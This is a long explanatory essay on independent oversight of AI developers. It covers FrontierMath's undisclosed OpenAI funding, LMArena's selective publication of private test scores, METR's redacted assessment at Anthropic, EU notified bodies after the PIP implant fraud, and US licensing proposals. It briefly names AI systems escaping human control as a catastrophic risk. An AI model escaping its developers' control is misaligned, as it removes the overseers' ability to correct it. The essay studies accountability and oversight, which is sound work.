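Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. This benchmark, or standard set of test questions, contained mathematics problems so hard that the best models of the time solved about 2% of them. Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems.

A benchmark like this loses its value if the answers leak, because a model can learn them in training. Contributors therefore signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or write them up in popular online tools. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which drew attention to the affair, says most contributors seem to have expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

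In fact OpenAI had most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. Under the contract, Epoch also could not name OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of December 20, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed the funding in its paper that day but did not explain until January who owned the problems and who could see the solutions.

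The contract only partly excuses Epoch, because it allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Epoch admits that many of them did not know this.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, it had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. A developer could keep that promise and still gain an advantage by trying several versions of a model on the problems and announcing the one that did best, or by training on similar problems.

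Epoch's answer was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This set did not exist yet in January 2025, as *bruce's shortform* pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum, so Epoch could not have used it to check the December score.

A holdout set of 50 problems would reveal a large advantage but not a small one. Suppose a model scores 25% on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen. If that reflects its true ability, it should solve about 12 or 13 of the held-out problems. The chance that it solves five or fewer is below 1%, so a result that low would be strong evidence of a problem. But if its true ability is 20%, it will typically solve about 10, and a model with a true ability of 25% would solve 10 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

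In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The December figure was higher, but not necessarily inflated. OpenAI had probably given the model more computing time, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December on a different benchmark, said that the released model was not the same one. Even so, the public had spent four months discussing the score of a model it could not use.

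Epoch could publish the lower score because its contract allowed it to test any model on the problems and report the results. That clause helped readers more than the verbal promise about training did. But Epoch could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so another evaluator could not easily repeat the test.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised, saying "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. At the time, it was taking on another commission from OpenAI, for even harder problems, so it could soon act on these promises.

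### The best of 27 attempts on LMArena

LMArena grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings on its leaderboard. In 2025 LMArena became a company and began selling evaluation services to developers.

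*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that LMArena let a few developers test unreleased variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, but LMArena did not deny the private testing.

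Publishing only the best score misleads readers even if every vote is honest. Each score contains some random error, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this error. Suppose a developer submits 27 variants that are all equally good, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve:

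1. The chance that one variant's error is below x standard errors is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x.
2. The chance that all 27 errors are below x is Φ(x)^27.
3. This equals 50% when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, which gives x ≈ 1.95.

Half the time, the best of the 27 will look at least 1.95 standard errors better than it is. The average overestimate is slightly higher, at about 2.0 standard errors, because very lucky results pull it up.

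On LMArena's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another should win ten times for every loss. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points from luck alone. A true lead of 22 points means winning 53% of comparisons. Where the leading models are close together, 22 points can move a model up several places.

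Singh and colleagues also tried this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names, and the scores differed by 17 points.

Real variants differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest score is also likely to pick a better model. If the variants' true scores vary by as much as the random error, the winner will score about 31 points above the average variant. About half of this lead will be real and half luck, but a reader who sees only the winner's score cannot tell how much of it is luck.

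The error due to luck shrinks if LMArena keeps collecting votes on the released model. With 1,000 votes from private testing and 3,000 new ones, an error of 22 points falls to between five and six, and it disappears if LMArena discards the earlier votes. But most of the publicity comes on the day of release, when there are few new votes.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received about 20% of all data from LMArena's comparisons and Google about 19%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. The data include real users' questions, which developers can train on. When the researchers added such data to a small model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test used a fixed set of questions and a language model as the judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard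 might well be smaller.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not try them, but it accepted one recommendation, to change how it chooses which models to show users.

LMArena's objection to publishing scores for unreleased models is reasonable, but it does not apply to publishing the number of variants. Readers who know that a score was the best of 27, and know its standard error, can allow for luck without learning anything about the other 26.

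In a separate case that month, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, adapted for conversation, reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. As with o3, the version released to the public was different from the one that earned the high score. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and updated the policy.

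### What Anthropic showed METR

METR had much deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

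METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Much of the published case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

| Published estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
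|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

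These public numbers are consistent with either a modest or a dramatic acceleration. METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Mowshowitz, that evidence included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

### How METR reported the redactions

METR opened its assessment with a statement about the redactions. It had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. A table then listed which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR noted that it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

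METR's readers at least know roughly how much they are taking on trust, whereas readers of FrontierMath and LMArena did not know that anything was missing. METR's readers are still taking a lot on trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An equally competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

METR's terms had improved by then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up the veto for the team that began work with employee-like access. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six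 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic didn't use the broader power, and it redacted much more once it had only the narrower one. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only an internal version of Anthropic's risk report, while the later team saw details of how the company trains its models. An evaluator with deep access will learn more trade secrets, so a long list of redactions doesn't by itself show that a developer is hiding bad news.

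Deep access also let METR catch a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR could publish this criticism despite the redactions.

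### Is METR independent enough?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. It can afford to refuse fees. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would exclude some METR staff from such work, since having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

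METR's published work is some evidence against the first charge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A captured evaluator is unlikely to have written that, but friendships could still affect subtler choices, such as how to interpret ambiguous data, and most of the ambiguous data in the November assessment is secret.

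The third charge is harder to answer. A certificate authority (CA) cannot stop a browser maker from examining its certificates, because they are in public logs. Anthropic, however, can end METR's access or offer it less next time. METR does work with several developers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report METR could also tell readers that, apart from exceptions it marked, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

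METR has a duty to keep developers' secrets, and a leak could lead all of them to withdraw its access. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Developers can reasonably demand good security from an evaluator, but what the evaluator may tell the public is a separate question.

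### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the redacted information was commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

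Byrne replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public report but asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's argument about helping competitors is much weaker against this request, provided that the committee can keep the copy confidential. Committee members may lack the expertise to judge the data themselves, but they could ask another evaluator whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

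Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned in September against building safety rules on evidence the public cannot see. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot just compare a developer's claims with an accepted standard. If evaluators reach their conclusions in private, other researchers cannot criticise their methods, and better standards will develop slowly. Financial auditors can keep their clients' records confidential partly because accountants already mostly agree on how to read them.

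### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what a developer's staff feel free to tell it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about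 safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it. Whoever is right, the dispute could make colleagues more careful about what they tell METR. Just over five weeks later, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. Interviews under such agreements will be useful only if staff have written rules on what they may disclose and some assurance that they will not be fired for an honest mistake.

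### What the proposed remedies would have changed

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, labels that would show readers how far an auditor had relied on the developer. They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice, recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. METR's work at Anthropic had the deep access of AAL-2 but covered only one question about the company.

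Other parts of their proposal matter more for these cases. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would keep developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator got the full one. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, who know the practical obstacles but would also work under the resulting rules.

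The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised September's open letter on evaluators inside AI companies, also has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The AI developer Anthropic has published its own criteria for evaluators. They should have expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

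| Remedy | FrontierMath | LMArena | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Readers would have seen that no outsider had verified the December score | Little change, because the levels are for audits of developers | Readers would have seen how far METR relied on Anthropic's data |
| Disclosure of funding and terms | Contributors would have known about the sponsor before they wrote any problems | Readers would have known about private testing | Little change, because METR already disclosed its terms |
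| Full reports for regulators | No change | No change | A regulator could have checked the redacted evidence |
| No financial or operational dependence | Epoch would have needed another source of money | LMArena could not have relied on income from developers | METR passes on money, but still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work |

Disclosure would have helped most with FrontierMath, and it would have required very little change. OpenAI could have paid for the same problems under the same contract, as long as the mathematicians and readers knew about it.

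LMArena needed a more specific rule requiring the evaluator to publish the number of attempts beside the score. It could have met a general promise of transparency by saying that developers may test models before release, without disclosing that Meta had tested 27. The same rule would suit FrontierMath, where a developer that holds the problems can run as many private tests as it likes, but only the developer knows how many it has run.

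None of these remedies would have given Byrne's committee the full METR report, since Brundage and colleagues mention regulators, and a parliamentary committee is not a regulator. They also wouldn't stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's criteria come closest to preventing this because they rule out operational dependence, but Anthropic decides who meets the criteria and can rewrite them. AEF-1 is voluntary too, which is one reason some legislators want independence rules in law.

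## European notified bodies, from the PIP breast implants to the AI Act

European Union law already has independence rules for certifiers. Some products, from pacemakers to lifts, can go on sale only after a notified body has checked them or how they are made. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that an EU country has designated for this work. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses them for a few kinds of AI system. Their best-known failure involved TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that for years approved a French factory that was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

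### How a country designates a notified body

Under the AI Act, each member state sets up a notifying authority to assess applicants and monitor the ones it accepts. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, the authority can leave the assessment to the national accreditation body. The authority cannot sell consulting, and the staff who assess an applicant cannot also make the final decision. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, specifying which kinds of AI system the body may assess (Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024)). The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not.

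The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to give each notified body a number and to keep a public list of the bodies and their permitted activities. The list works like a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs). It shows which bodies the EU trusts, but not what they have approved.

Notified bodies must tell their notifying authority which certificates they issue, refuse or withdraw, according to *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (Springlex, 2024). A separate EU database will show the public certificates for only some AI systems. Its entries for police and border systems will be closed to the public, and it will not cover AI inside products such as medical devices.

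A manufacturer can normally choose any notified body in any member state and pays that body's fee. The certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a careful authority in one country cannot protect its citizens from a lax notified body in another. The web has the same weakness, because any trusted CA can issue a certificate for any site.

### What TÜV Rheinland inspected at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), in the south of France, chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. A French company in the TÜV Rheinland group carried out the factory checks. PIP had approval for implants containing a medical-grade gel, but secretly filled many with a cheaper gel that it made itself.

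Directive 93/42, then in force, let a manufacturer qualify mainly through its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and testing products. The notified body examined the design documents, approved the quality system and audited the manufacturer regularly. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the manufacturer had to supply all necessary information and allow inspections, including unannounced ones. The directive was unclear about when a notified body had to carry out such inspections.

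*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) states that TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that staff had hidden the evidence before each visit.

Comparing PIP's purchases with its sales could have exposed the fraud without a surprise visit. For example, a factory that sells 50,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs 15 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only two tonnes of the approved gel, and it had no large stock left over, most of the implants must contain something else. A manufacturer could forge its invoices, but the auditor could check them with the supplier.

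The fraud came out when the French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010. PIP's implants had been rupturing unusually often, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The health ministry later advised the women concerned to have the implants removed as a precaution (Cour d'appel de Paris (2021)). Unlike TÜV Rheinland's auditors, the regulator had evidence from patients and no commercial relationship with PIP.

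### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read the business records, tested implants and visited without warning. The German courts asked the EU's highest court whether the directive required any of this.

The court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to do any of the three. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent notified body owes them compensation.

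This rule is hard to apply when a manufacturer hides its fraud carefully. The best warning signs at PIP were in its purchasing records, which TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to read. A notified body that checked less would also find fewer reasons to investigate. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* said that the judgment raised more questions than it answered. The German Federal Court rejected Schmitt's claim that June because it saw no sign of a problem that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to investigate.

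### Ten years in the French courts

French judges were tougher on TÜV Rheinland, but they took a decade to settle the main question.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Annuls the 2015 decision and sends the case to Paris |
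| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Partly liable, with many claims rejected |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liable, but with a dispute over dates |

The Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland responsible whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Jones Day reports that the 2018 ruling relied instead on what the auditors said they had checked at PIP. Such statements make it harder for an auditor to argue later that it had no duty to check.

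In 2021, the Aix court became the first appeal court to rule against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021)). The company contested the Paris ruling that followed, saying that the ruling contradicted both the Schmitt judgment and a Versailles appeal court decision from that January.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on four of these cases together. Its *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) states that a notified body faced with signs of non-compliance must check the devices, check the manufacturer's records of raw material purchases or visit unannounced. The records of gel purchases at PIP were such a sign. French judges thus narrowed the gap left by Schmitt by asking what the auditors should have noticed during the audits they did carry out.

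The timing of those audits limits the certifier's liability. In another of the May rulings (Cour de cassation, 2023), the judges overturned part of an appeal decision that had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001. The appeal court had itself found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have spotted the discrepancies in November 2004, which would have been too late to prevent the earlier sales.

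TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the 2021 appeal decisions had differed widely. Courts in two countries, and sometimes within one, had indeed disagreed about the same audits, but tens of thousands of women had meanwhile waited more than ten years to learn whether TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, owed them anything. Lawsuits can win compensation but are far too slow to protect the next customer. Browser makers can act against a failed CA in hours, though they cannot make it compensate anyone.

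### Joint assessments, unannounced visits and a shortage

The EU began tightening its supervision of notified bodies before the PIP court cases had ended. From 2013, a country had to assess its medical-device notified bodies jointly with experts from other member states and the Commission, which made it harder for a national authority to be lenient towards a local company. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every three years, and that they compare the quantities of important raw materials with the number of finished products.

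A new medical-device regulation made the main reforms binding in 2017. It requires notified bodies to carry out a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years, less often than the Commission had recommended, and to test samples of the product. These requirements settled most of the doubt that remained after Schmitt for devices under the new rules.

The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. Some lost all or part of their designation, while others gave up the work or merged, so the fall does not show how many were incompetent. TÜV Rheinland remained a notified body and later qualified under the new regulation.

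Under that regulation, every notified body had to apply for designation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, but notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. The EU then gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, depending on the device's risk. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* reported that the Commission expected a total of 43 notified bodies for medical devices and 12 for laboratory tests.

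Stricter supervision probably improved the notified bodies that remained, but it also made each of them harder to remove. If an authority closes one while the others have long queues, hospitals may lose access to safe devices.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most AI systems do not need a notified body, including many that the AI Act calls "high-risk". The European Commission's text of *Article 43* and the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) divide them up as follows:

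| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Start of the rules | Original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow official standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Systems for other sensitive uses, such as hiring or education | The provider | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
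| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2027 |

The biometric systems include remote face recognition and software meant to infer emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies.

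The second row may cover more providers than lawmakers intended. Providers can assess their own biometric systems only if they follow either harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write and the Commission accepts, or the Commission's substitute specifications. The standards are late, which is one reason for the new dates. If neither the standards nor the specifications exist by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body at the same time.

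Countries have also been slow to designate those bodies. The European Commission cited the delays when it proposed the amendments. The final law attributes part of the postponement to late national arrangements but does not give the number of designated bodies. In July 2026 the German certifiers' association, TÜV-Verband, was still asking for designation procedures (*KI-MIG*).

For AI inside products, the bottleneck may be less severe. The AI Act has always let certifiers that check products under other EU laws also assess the AI in those products, if their authority has confirmed that they meet the Act's main requirements on independence and competence. The 2026 amendments clarified this power and required these certifiers to apply for designation under the AI Act itself by January 28, 2028. This helps manufacturers prepare early, but a certifier experienced with pacemakers may not know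 how to test a neural network.

### Independence without a change of paymaster

*Article 31* of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting that might compromise their judgement. The body must have liability insurance and enough in-house experts to judge any work it gives to subcontractors. Such experts could have helped Symantec supervise its partner firms.

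Notified bodies also have a legal right to information that AI evaluators usually have to negotiate for. Anthropic, for example, could end METR's access after an unwelcome report. A notified body can examine the provider's training and test data, run its own tests and, if nothing else is enough, demand access to the model itself. A provider that refused would not get its certificate.

However, the provider still normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. This gives the notified body a reason to be lenient even if it meets every requirement of Article 31.

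The 2026 amendments partly break this link for one group of systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, is now responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body has less reason to please the provider. Since few high-risk systems need an outside assessment, the arrangement will mostly cover biometric ones.

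The AI Act did not adopt the two main reforms that followed PIP. Its own procedure requires periodic audits, but none has to be unannounced, and it has no general system of joint assessments by several countries. Medical devices with AI will still get surprise audits under their own regulation, but a provider of face-recognition software might not. Such a provider could prepare a misleading demonstration much more easily than PIP could hide drums of silicone.

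### Withdrawing a designation

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, a notifying authority that suspects a notified body is incompetent or neglecting its duties must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body has 10 days to tell its clients, and the authority has three months to report on the effect on existing certificates.

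The authority must also order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. These certificates get no grace period. Identifying them could be slow, because a poor assessment does not prove that the system is bad. Google and Symantec had the same difficulty with 30,000 certificates that nobody could vouch for.

If the authority only suspends or restricts the body, its other certificates can stay valid if, within a month, the authority confirms that they involve no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. They can also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and can still oversee the existing ones. If the body can't oversee them, each provider has three months to show that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

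After a full withdrawal, a certificate remains valid for nine months only if both of these conditions hold:

- The authorities in the provider's country confirm that the AI system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility immediately, and finishes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

The authorities can extend the nine months by three months at a time, up to "12 months in total", though the wording leaves some doubt about whether that total includes the first nine. A notified body that closes voluntarily must give a year's notice if it planned the closure. Its certificates can also last nine more months if another body takes responsibility for them.

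These conditions are stricter than a browser's staged removal of a CA, which leaves old certificates valid until they expire. The stricter approach makes sense because a web certificate will soon last at most 47 days, while one for a high-risk AI system can last four or five years, and somebody has to keep watching the system during that time. The second condition is the weak point. If the remaining notified bodies are fully booked, providers who did nothing wrong will lose their certificates, and an authority that expects this has a reason to issue only a warning.

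Authorities may also hesitate to act against a notified body because its failure reflects badly on whoever designated it. Under Article 37 of the AI Act, the European Commission can investigate a notified body, demand the authority's files and ask the country to act. If the country does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself, after a procedure that involves a committee of member states. Browser makers can remove a certificate authority in fewer steps, but a notified body gets a hearing and published legal grounds, which Entrust and Netlock had no right to.

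### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The arrangement is different for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, agree to test those models themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test them too.

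The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one that the developer has already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call, and found nobody suitable. That exception is understandable while so few people can do this work, but a developer that offers poor terms may also find nobody suitable.

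Evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. To count as independent, they should not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria, and no authority checks this in advance. The developer then describes the evaluation in a report to the AI Office, which can question the choice of evaluator.

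If the AI Office concludes that an evaluator was too close to the developer, it can raise this with the developer, but it has no list from which to remove the evaluator, who could keep working for other companies. The code also has what the European Parliament and Council call "limited legal effect", and signing it does not create a legal presumption that a model complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. This arrangement is closer to the random assignment in Gujarat than anything in the code, because the developer does not choose the experts.

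In September 2026 TÜV-Verband called for independent bodies to test powerful AI models before release. Its members, which include TÜV Rheinland, would presumably want to do the testing. Extending the notified-body system to these models would give evaluators a legal right of access and would let an authority remove a bad evaluator. Developers would also choose and pay their own evaluators, as manufacturers usually do under that system, unless the Commission chose the evaluator, as it now does for some biometric systems.

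## The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot, licences that the state can revoke

Several American proposals would have governments license private evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI developers. As with a notified body in Europe, the developer would normally choose and pay its IVO, and a public authority could revoke the IVO's licence. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Connecticut has already enacted a smaller scheme.

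### From regulatory markets to a model law

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". A government decides how safe it wants AI to be and licenses private regulators to bring developers to that level. Developers must pay one of these regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

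Supporters point out that legislators and agencies understand the most advanced AI systems less well than the companies building them do, and that any detailed rule would soon become outdated. An IVO could hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new law. Competition between IVOs should also reward better methods.

But competition will reward leniency instead if a lax IVO can expect to keep its licence. Suppose laxness would bring an IVO extra profit of g a year, its licence is worth V, and the government has a probability p of catching it each year and revoking the licence. Looking only at the money, laxness pays if:

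g > p × V

If lax work earns a licence holder an extra $5 million a year and the licence is worth $40 million, lax work is profitable unless the yearly chance of being caught is above 12.5%. The scheme therefore depends on how well the government can detect poor work and whether it is willing to revoke licences.

### Which developers would need an IVO

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It sorts them by size:

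| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and a licensed IVO |

The yearly auditor needs no licence. It checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough and whether the company monitors and reduces risks well enough, including risks from models it uses only internally.

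"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an AI system escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

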